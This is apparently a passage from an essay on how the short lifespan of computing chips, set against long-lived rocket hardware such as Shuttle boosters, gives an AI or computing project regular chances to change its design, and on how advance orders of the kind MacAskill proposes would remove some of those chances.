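Computing hardware also has a much shorter life than a rocket's steel. NASA has booster cases from the Shuttle for flights into the 2030s. It could keep the Shuttle's engine except for the electronics, and a project's inherited hardware would be mostly electronics. Some chips fail, and owners replace many others long before they stop working, because newer ones do the same work with less electricity. If a project replaced a fifth of its original chips each year, it would have none left after five years, and each purchase would be a chance to buy chips that suited another design. Advance orders of the kind MacAskill proposes would remove some of those chances.

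The trained models and software do not wear out, and as long as the project keeps running them, it will want new chips that run them well. Because hardware has a short life, changing the design becomes cheaper at regular intervals, but someone with authority over the budget still has to ask for the change before the next order goes out.
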